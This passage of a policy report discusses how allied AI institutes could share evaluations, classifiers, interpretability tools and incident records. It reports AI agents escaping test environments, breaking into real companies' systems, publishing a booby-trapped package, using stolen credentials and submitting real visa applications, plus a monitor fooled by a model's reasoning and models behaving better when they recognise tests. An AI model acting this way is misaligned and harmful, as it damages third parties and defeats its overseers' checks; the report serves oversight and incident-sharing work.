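When an outside evaluator tests a company's private model, one side usually has to take a risk. The company can hand over the weights, or the evaluator can send its questions to the company and rely on a promise not to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. Even an honest company may let test questions leak into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence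 of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
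2. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects from the published source code, to make sure that nobody has altered the software.
3. The company uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and marking code. Nothing runs until both approve.
4. The enclave sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

Each side can also keep parts of its own code secret. The enclave then restricts those parts to an agreed list of operations that cannot send data out.

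In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the British institute tried this with OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. *OpenMined's Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls the trial small-scale. It involved no real secrets, since the model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the test consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets. Outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that hid the model's weights from them and their prompts from Google. The research institute AVERI used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean setting.

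Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these companies could defeat the protection if they worked together, and that outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. In this pilot, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to help Google. Normally, an independent cloud company would have been a further safeguard. An allied institute should ask for a cloud company with no stake in the result.

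For allies, the main attraction is that one institute can share a test's results with another without revealing the test. But if only scores leave the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts, so an institute has to check its marking code on other models first. The error rates in the third joint exercise suggest that this will take some work. NIST began its own collaboration with OpenMined in March 2026, so there is at least some American interest.

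### A nuclear safeguard built from classified knowledge

Governments can sometimes turn secret knowledge into a tool that they can share more widely than the knowledge itself. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into types, and its purpose is to detect attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. Most of a company's staff are not allowed to know nuclear secrets, so they cannot judge how close a model's answer comes to one.

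The agency's experts first tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about topics such as nuclear medicine or power stations. The list was less sensitive than the knowledge behind it, so the agency could give it to Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which it then tested on several hundred artificial prompts.

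The classifier sorted about 96% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raising no false alarms. These are good results, but a test with a few hundred artificial prompts is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 0.5%. On a service with a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, a rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 false alarms. The classifier would also miss about one dangerous prompt in twenty, so it can only be one safeguard among several.

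An alliance could use the same method for biology. British specialists could write the warning signs, and a Japanese developer could build the classifier without learning what the specialists know. But anyone who can query a classifier without limit can find out which wordings it misses, and perhaps which details it treats as dangerous. The developer should therefore run the classifier on its own servers and limit queries. For the same reason, an institute that shares a finished classifier should offer access to it before offering a copy.

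### A release decision for one biology test

Suppose the British institute has a biology test of 160 questions, and its Japanese counterpart wants to use it on a Japanese company's private model. Sixty are proxy questions with harmless answers. The other 100, from the earlier example, have hazardous answers. A biologist in London reads these 100 and finds that, even without the answers, 15 would give an attacker an idea, while the other 85 are harmless.

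The draft exemption would let London send the 85 questions without their answers, but this would still share too much. The Japanese institute would put each question to a powerful model with its safeguards off, perhaps ten times. If the model were right most of the time, its most common answer to each question would usually be correct, and the institute would soon have a fairly good copy of the answer key that London had withheld. Clause 3 of the exemption should therefore also exclude any question to which a correct answer would be hazardous.

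London can then decide as follows.

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Harness | Use Inspect, which is already public |
| Written protocol | Send it, including the number of attempts, without the biology prompts |
| 60 proxy questions and answers | Send them to the Japanese institute but do not publish them |
| 100 hazardous questions and their answer key | Keep them in London and run them only in an enclave |
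| Elicitation prompts | Load them into the enclave with the questions |
| Scores | Send the total and its margin of error |
| Transcripts | Let the enclave delete them |

The Japanese institute runs the proxy questions first. If the company's model does badly, the testing can stop. If it does well, London loads the hazardous questions into an enclave and the company loads its model. Suppose the model answers 70 of the 100 correctly. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the Japanese institute can conclude that the model scores well above a biologist who gets 45%.

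London should send only the total score. If it also reported which answers were correct, anyone who could put similar questions to the model elsewhere would learn which of its answers to believe. London should also limit the company to a few runs for each model. With a thousand runs, the company could test a thousand slightly different versions and keep the most dangerous one without ever seeing a question. A well-meaning company might instead keep the version with the lowest score, and the test would then stop measuring what the model knows.

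The arrangement's drawbacks are that London has to prepare the enclave and Tokyo cannot investigate a surprising result without help. The arrangement would be unnecessary if the Japanese company published the model's weights, because London could then download the model, run the test on its own computers and send Tokyo the score.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

A secret test may be wrong, and outsiders would have no way to find out. In the third joint exercise, the institutes discovered the faulty simulated computers because they could read the transcripts. Researchers were able to show that the BBQ bias test partly measures reasoning because its questions are public. A hidden biology test may have similar faults. An institute might also choose questions that favour its own country's companies. Given how CoCom's members suspected one another, somebody will accuse it of this.

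Institutes can partly answer this objection. A specialist from another member could read the questions in London, take no copies away and publish an opinion on whether they measure what the London institute says they do. The institute could also run the test on two versions of one model, from before and after its developer removed the hazardous knowledge. If both versions got the same score, the test or the removal would be faulty.

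London can also publish a hash of the complete test file before testing begins, so that an inspector can later confirm that London did not change the questions after seeing the results. The hash does not reveal the questions, because nobody can guess all 100 word for word.

These checks would satisfy other governments more than they would satisfy the public, or a company that lost a market because of a score it could not examine. The company has a stronger complaint than the public. Before a government restricts a model based on a secret test, it should let a security-cleared specialist chosen by the company read the questions and check the marking. If the government refuses, it should base the restriction on a test it is willing to show.

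## Sharing interpretability tools

An ally who doubts a model's test score may want to examine the model's internals. Most of the methods for doing so are already public, and few are as dangerous to share as the answers to a test of hazardous biology knowledge. But using them requires access to the model, and companies keep the weights of the models that allies most want to examine secret.

### Probes and feature dictionaries

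Each layer of a language model represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe, the small classifier described earlier, applies a formula to those numbers. Suppose a model used only three numbers per word. A researcher gives it a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and finds that twice the first number minus the third is usually above 1 for the false ones. A new statement produces 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives 1.6, so the model probably represents that statement as false. The same formula wouldn't work on another model, because the first number would mean something else there.

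Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds concepts that the researcher did not choose in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a mixture of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that trigger a feature to work out what it stands for.

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published such dictionaries for seven of its models with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Each dictionary fits one layer of one model, so a full set for Qwen3-8B has 36, one for each layer. Each layer of that model has 4,096 activations per word, and each of its dictionaries has about 65,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 can be active at once. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the active features by strength and found one for the Chinese language. Suppressing that feature removed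 the Chinese text.

### From published methods to the model itself

| Output | What an ally can do with it | What it gives away | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Repeat the research on its own models | Nothing new | Anyone |
| General code | Avoid writing the same software again | Almost nothing | Anyone |
| Probe or dictionary for one model | Examine that model, if it has access to the activations | Parts of the model's design, and what its owner watches for | Whoever may examine the model |
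| Findings about an unreleased model | Decide what to test before launch | Weaknesses, and sometimes ideas for training | Named staff at member institutes, if the developer agrees |
| Activations | Build its own probes | In large enough amounts, the weights | Institutes working on the owner's computers |
| Weights | Run any experiment | The whole model | Nobody, unless the developer has published them |

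Besides its labels, a dictionary for a private model would reveal the width of the model's layers, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. Each feature in a Qwen3-8B dictionary, for example, is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is the width of that model's layers. Knowledge of a model's internals can also help someone weaken its safeguards.

### Whether explaining a model helps anyone build a better one

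Several interpretability findings about existing models have influenced new ones, and some researchers now use interpretability tools during training. This complicates the usual argument for sharing interpretability work freely, which is that it helps people understand models rather than build them. For example, finding a model's feature for Chinese does not make the model more capable.

The best-known case of interpretability research influencing model design began with the discovery of induction heads. These are parts of a model that find an earlier use of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a report has mentioned "Inspector Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Inspector". Other researchers were developing state-space models, which keep a running memory of a text instead of comparing every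 word with every other. Those comparisons take about 100 times as much work when a text is ten times as long, so state-space models were an attractive alternative, but traditional ones had no equivalent of induction heads. According to Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later state-space model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits it with improving two more models, H3 and BASED.

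Potts also credits years of research on attention, the mechanism that compares words, with many fundamental improvements. Some of that research concerns the attention sink, a model's tendency to direct much of its attention to the first word of a text, whatever that word is. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a small filter after the attention step, and the share of attention going to the first word fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the score on a general knowledge test rose from 58.8% to 60.8%, and scores on a test of long texts rose by more than ten points. However, Qiu and colleagues attribute the filter's success to other properties, such as the fact that it blocks much of the attention step's output depending on the current word, and they describe the weaker attention sink as a result of that blocking. They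 also found the best filter by comparing more than 30 variants, so trial and error probably deserves most of the credit.

The evidence from training is more direct. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, for retracting or correcting its own false claims. They had a larger model with web search judge a sample of corrections, then trained the probes to predict its judgments. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much per correction as the larger model. The finished system was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original model, with no loss on standard tests.

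Of that improvement, 10 of the 58 percentage points came from changes in how the model wrote by default. The other 48 came from the surrounding system, which inserted corrections into the text as the model wrote it. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and the other 35 came from the rest of the text becoming more accurate as a result. For export control, the low cost matters more than the improvement, because a probe can supply the automatic grading that reinforcement learning needs in subjects that have no answer key.

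The Qwen team used features in training too. Penalising the language features reduced unwanted Chinese in a small model from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, and in the larger Qwen3-8B from 0.96% to 0.66%. In a similar run on Qwen3-8B, the general knowledge score fell by two points and the coding score rose by more than two. The team also tried to steer a model towards better answers that it could then learn from, but steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps. Steering could easily make the model repeat itself endlessly, so the team used the repetitive answers as examples of what to avoid.

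*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Steerling-8B, that was trained to be interpretable from the start. It can trace its output to words in the prompt, recognisable concepts and training data. It performs about as well as open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. Those models presumably differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that interpretability reduced the computation needed. But the result weakens the assumption that interpretable models must perform worse, which had been a reason to think this research was safe to share.

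Prasad and colleagues work for Goodfire, an American company that wants to make such methods a normal part of training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire wants developers to see the two lessons separately and keep only the arithmetic, which it expects will let models learn from fewer examples. The company has a commercial interest in this prediction, and its techniques so far handle only fairly simple behaviour. Even so, officials can no longer approve a tool just because its makers call it an interpretability tool.

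### The evidence that the gains are small

These cases are a small part of a large field. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to be more useful, cite a study of how other researchers refer to interpretability papers. Most of those researchers took ideas from the papers but did not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. On a benchmark for steering models, ordinary prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods.

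Interpretability has also made only a modest contribution to safety. Potts wrote in August 2025 that it had not come close to making AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its answers, and as far as the public knows OpenAI fixed the problem without examining the model's internals. There has been some progress since. Anthropic analysed internal activations in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The Qwen team used features to find gaps in its safety training data and wrote 4,000 examples to fill them. Training on these and 4,000 existing examples raised accuracy on a safety test to 77.8%, compared with 71.8% for 8,000 existing examples and 78.8% for 120,000.

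Much of this work is also public, and the Chinese company Alibaba published some of the most useful parts. If Washington refused to share a general method for training feature dictionaries with Britain, Alibaba would still have it. By the earlier calculation for leaks, sharing the method would add very little harm even if it were certain to leak, because almost as much harm is possible without it.

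A control list therefore doesn't need an entry for interpretability as a whole. The draft entry for elicitation techniques already covers a setting developed to raise a model's success at hacking by ten percentage points, whether the tester found it by trying prompts or by studying activations. That entry would not cover an unpublished finding that would make training much cheaper, which might help every developer. The institute should treat such a finding as the developer's confidential information and ask before passing it on.

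### The debate over publication

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of their work to publish. Orgad and colleagues count performance gains among the field's benefits, but they cite several essays from 2023 that treat such gains as a dual-use problem.

Supporters of publication argue that far more people already work on making models stronger than on understanding them, so one more paper on model internals adds little to capabilities work but helps interpretability research a lot. Open work also attracts academics who might otherwise work on capabilities, and tools improve when thousands of people use them and report faults. Some add that beginners worry too much about publishing, since a first project is unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

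Those who favour more secrecy reply that the field looks harmless mainly because it is still weak. Anyone who understood a model well enough to guarantee its behaviour would probably also know how to improve it, and improving models is easier than making them safe. A few discoveries may also account for most of the field's effect on capabilities, so a record of harmless publications is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless. Some of them would share findings only within a trusted group whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Others propose, as a compromise, publishing routine work immediately but showing the riskiest findings to a small group first.

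The supporters have the better case for methods and general code, where there is little evidence of harm and secrecy would have serious drawbacks. The compromise suits findings about unreleased models, and allied institutes could form the small circle. Their promise not to use a finding to build a stronger model is more credible than a rival developer's, because their job is to test models. But staff change jobs, so each institute should keep a record of who has read the most sensitive findings.

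Sometimes an institute should share a detector with other institutes but keep it from the developer. If a developer trains a model to avoid triggering a probe, the model may learn to fool the probe and continue the behaviour. Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions of this training have this problem. In its hallucination work, it ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes could still detect false claims in the trained model. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of behaviour. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and others for testing, which would work only if the institutes kept the testing tools private, as they do with test questions.

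### Why access is the harder question

An institute in Tokyo could receive every probe an American company had ever made and still learn almost nothing about the company's latest model, because it would not have the model's activations, which the probes need as input. Governments could therefore agree to share interpretability tools without giving their allies much they could use.

| Arrangement | What the developer reveals | What the ally cannot check |
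|---|---|---|
| Work on open-weight models | Nothing that it has not already published | Whether a private model works in the same way |
| Remote queries to a private model | The results that its server returns | Whether the server is running the model that customers will use |
| Researchers on the developer's premises | Whatever the visitors see and hear, including training methods and security | Whether the findings still hold after the visitors leave |

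**Open-weight models** are the easiest place to start because allies can download the same model, run the same experiment and compare results without asking permission. They can also learn practical skills that published papers leave out. But until recently, researchers made little use of the strongest open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, about 61% studied models that scored below 40% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Cost was probably part of the reason, since just running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of specialised memory.

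Researchers can't settle a question about a private model by studying open ones. In the July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, an open model, the best American models were still well ahead at hacking. A probe that works on Kimi K3 shows that the method is sound, but the institute would have to train a new probe for an American model.

**Remote queries** let a researcher study a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Researchers can write such experiments with NNsight, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs them on large open-weight models. A query goes through these steps:

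1. The researcher writes ordinary code that says which activations to read or change.
2. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server.
3. The server carries out those operations while the model runs.
4. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

Researchers can change a model's internal values without holding its weights. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a few lines of code set three values inside a model, which then completed a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

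NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, so a developer would need stricter rules for a private one. NNsight lets users alter weights and run training, and the developer would have to disable anything that could export the weights. It would also have to limit how much activation data users can download. At two bytes per number, the activations from every layer of Qwen3-8B come to about 295 kilobytes per word, so 54,000 words would produce as much data as the model's weights. Somebody with enough matching inputs and outputs from a layer can calculate the weights inside it. The server should therefore train the probe itself and return only its results. A simple probe for one layer has only 4,097 numbers.

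The two sides could agree on the permitted queries in advance. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

Suppose the Japanese institute wants to know whether an American company's unreleased model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The institute sends 1,000 prompts that look like tests and 1,000 that look like ordinary use, and the server trains a probe to tell them apart from the activations. The institute then runs a safety test of 500 questions:

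| Probe's result | Questions | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognised a test | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Model did not | 350 | 28 | 8% |
| All questions | 500 | 31 | 6.2% |

The overall score may be too reassuring, because customers will rarely use the model in a way that looks like a test. The 150 questions may instead have been easier. To find out, the institute has the server suppress the signal that the probe detected and repeat those questions. If the number of harmful answers rises from 3 to about 12, recognition was probably the cause of the low count, and 8% is the better estimate. The institute learns this from a few counts, without receiving any activations.

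The institute still has to trust the company's server. The company could run a different model, by mistake or on purpose, and it can read the institute's prompts and probe. A secure enclave would help with both problems if the company agreed to use one. Otherwise, the institute can repeat some of the prompts through the public service after launch and check whether the answers match.

**Visiting researchers** can investigate much more than they could with remote queries. A visitor who gets a strange result can ask the engineer who trained the model, change the experiment and try again the same afternoon. With remote queries, the institute might wait weeks for the company to permit a new operation. But visitors also learn how the company works, which rules about copying files can't prevent. The Bucy report ranked this kind of continuing contact among the most effective ways of passing on technology.

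Visits are also easy to interrupt. The American order of June 2026 shut out even Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British visitor studying Fable 5 would have had to stop that day. Colleagues in London could not have repeated the work from the visitor's notes, because they had no access to the model either. A developer that accepts visitors should therefore let the visitors' institute rerun the main experiments remotely. Before going home, the visitors should write those experiments in a form that the server can run.

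## Sharing incident data

An allied institute can wait a few weeks for a test set or a probe, but it needs a report of a dangerous failure within days. Often the developer has not fixed the weakness by then, and the report is most useful to an attacker before the fix.

### What an incident record contains

Governments have not settled what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes both events that caused real harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a narrower "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. This definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as jailbreaks.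 An ally would want to hear about both control incidents and attacker-caused events, and a shared form should ask which kind occurred.

The main fields of a record differ a good deal in how much they would help someone repeat the incident.

| Field | What it contains | Use to a defender | Use to an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, safeguards switched on | Check whether it runs the same model | Choose which model to try |
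| Setting | Test or ordinary use, tools, network access | Look for the same set-up | Slight |
| Events | What the model did, and when somebody noticed | Search its own logs for similar signs | Slight in a summary, great in a full transcript |
| Cause | The fault or behaviour behind the event | Decide what to repair | Some, until the repair |
| Method | Prompts, commands or software flaws | Reproduce the event and block it | Nearly everything needed |
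| Harm | Who suffered and how | Judge the urgency | Find organisations with weak security |
| Fix | What the developer has changed, and what remains | Copy the repair | Find out what is still exposed |

A defender can often act on the cause of an incident without knowing the method. If a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, other institutes need a warning to check their own connections, but not the commands the model typed afterwards. For a jailbreak, however, the developer needs the prompts, because it cannot reliably block an attack it has never seen.

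An attack method usually becomes less dangerous after the developer fixes the flaw it exploits. Open-weight models are an exception, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Details of a jailbreak for such a model may need protection for as long as people use the model.

### Where reports go now

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Whether foreign governments can see it |
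|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | Whoever runs the database | Yes, if the database is public |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No right to individual reports |
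| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other member companies | No |
| American duty of 9 October 2026 | AI companies | Federal officials | No announced right |

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its framework for reporting AI incidents, a form with 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory for anyone who adopts the form, but it doesn't oblige any company to report. Allied institutes that filled in the same fields could combine their records with less work.

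Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. This is the most promising clause for an ally in any of these schemes, but Britain's AISI may not qualify because it is not a regulator.

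California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass reports to the federal government and must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Reports filed in California will not reach other governments, such as Canada's, unless someone arranges to share them.

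One event in July 2026 tested both laws. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

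The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its information-sharing agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Allied institutes would most like to hear about these subjects, but governments are not parties to the agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades companies on safety, found that details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

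The American duty began with an odd episode. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this in October. On 9 October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

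The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build the reporting system, which should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The agencies' guidance, published the same week, is voluntary and advises companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as future work.

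### Four incidents during security tests

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July 2026. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. On 27 July it told two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but it could not immediately reach the third. It published an account on 30 July.

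In each test the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access. In fact there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
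- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

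Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, so Anthropic ran a wider search of roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

The following table sorts the fields for all four incidents. Allied institutes would also receive the fields in the public column, and each affected company would receive only the details about itself.

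| Field | Public | Allied institutes | Affected companies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Names of the released models, and the fact that one was internal | Exact versions and the safeguards switched off | Nothing more |
| Setting | A hacking test with accidental internet access | How the mistake arose and how to check for it | Times and addresses of the connections |
| Events | A dated summary | A detailed timeline without the victims' names | Every action on the company's own systems |
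| Cause | The open connection and the model's behaviour | The experiments behind that judgement | The company's own weaknesses |
| Method | A general description, such as "weak passwords" | Redacted transcripts, for named readers | Commands used and credentials stolen |
| Harm | Number of organisations and type of damage | Each victim's sector and country | Data copied, changed or deleted |
| Fix | Changes to tests and monitoring | Known gaps in the monitoring | What to reset or restore |

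Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could check its analysis, and at first withheld transcripts of the other incidents to protect the victims. It also disclosed that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other developers with similar monitors needed to know this, but it would also be useful to anyone trying to get an agent past one. It would have been sensible to tell developers and institutes a month before publishing it.

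The field for the cause changed most. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An institute that had acted on the July account alone would have checked its network and might not have tested the model.

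In November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still blamed faulty test environments and argued that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented such failures. The two explanations are compatible, since Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anyone sharing records should number each version and send corrections to everyone who received the earlier one.

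A short warning on 24 July, six days before the public account, could have helped allied institutes. Telling them to check that their hacking tests could not reach the internet would have identified no victim and given attackers nothing useful. The sender could have supplied other details later.

Institutes also produce their own incident records, as AISI did on 4 August after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the warning about accidental connections would not have helped. The developer would learn more from an institute's record than from another company's, because the institute may have tried conditions the developer had not.

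### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol's labels to tell recipients how widely they may share a report. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
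| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The public column of the previous table would be TLP:CLEAR, the label on the American agencies' guidance. Most of the institutes' column would be TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Plain AMBER, which also allows sharing with clients, would be a mistake there because it is unclear who an AI institute's clients are, and a ministry or a friendly developer might claim to be one. The redacted transcripts would be RED. The affected companies' details should usually be AMBER, so that a company can warn customers whose data the model copied.

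A sender should label each part of a report separately. Otherwise one dangerous prompt makes the whole report RED, and the engineer who could have fixed the fault never reads the harmless parts.

The labels depend on trust. They are not a legal classification, and the only penalty for ignoring one may be losing access to future reports. They also don't authorize transfers under export law, so a sender still needs an exemption for any controlled material.

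### Microsoft's early warnings to partners

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given selected security companies details of flaws in its software before it releases the fixes. Once a fix is released, attackers compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed the fix. Having the details in advance means the companies' products can block these attacks from the first day. The companies promise to keep the details secret.

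In March 2012, within days of Microsoft patching a flaw in Windows' remote-access software, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. The code could crash a computer but did not give an attacker control. The researcher who found the flaw recognised his data in the file, and Microsoft said the code appeared to match information it had given to partners. That May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

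The 2025 case was more serious, though it is less certain that there was a leak. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released its first fixes. They eventually compromised more than 400 organisations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked details of the flaws. The timing was suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a contest in May, and attackers might have found them independently.

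Microsoft restricted the programme without publishing any proof of a leak. In August it said that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive working examples, only a written description at the same time as the fix. The main country affected was China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours.

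The new criterion suits AI incidents. Even an honest partner may have to hand over whatever it receives, so an institute should ask each recipient which laws could force it to disclose a report, including to its own intelligence services. Microsoft's substitute is also useful, because a written description of a jailbreak, sent after the developer has blocked it, would let most allies check their own systems. The few that need the prompts could receive them under stricter conditions.

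The programme continued because Microsoft judged that early warning was worth the risk. But it took two months to trace a 2012 leak of one flaw to one company among dozens of partners. An AI alliance with ten institutes has fewer possible sources to check, and can make tracing easier by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the data.

### What nuclear operators learned to share

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling water. Because the reactor was at low power and somebody noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, the plant suffered little damage. Engineers at the manufacturer warned in internal memos that other operators could make the same mistake, but the warning never reached the plants.

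Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also reduced the cooling water, and part of the core melted. The earlier near miss had done almost no harm, but a report of it would have been among the most valuable documents in the industry. A reporting threshold based on injuries, like California's for a loss of control, would not have covered the near miss, and a newspaper would not have reported it.

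Later in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to exchange experience. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, operators worldwide set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include Russian and Chinese companies. Members send it confidential reports and inspect one another's plants. Governments have a separate exchange, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency, in which national authorities file reports that only participating countries can read. The public usually gets a short description and a severity rating from zero to seven.

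This separation is very close to what the AI institutes need, and it has lasted for decades between countries that distrust each other. AI companies are likely to share less, for two reasons. First, anyone with an internet connection may be able to repeat a jailbreak they read about, whereas knowing how a valve failed at one nuclear plant does not let a stranger cause the same failure at another. Second, a report about one AI company's failure helps its rivals attract customers, whereas nuclear operators in different countries seldom compete for them.

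### Why companies would rather keep quiet

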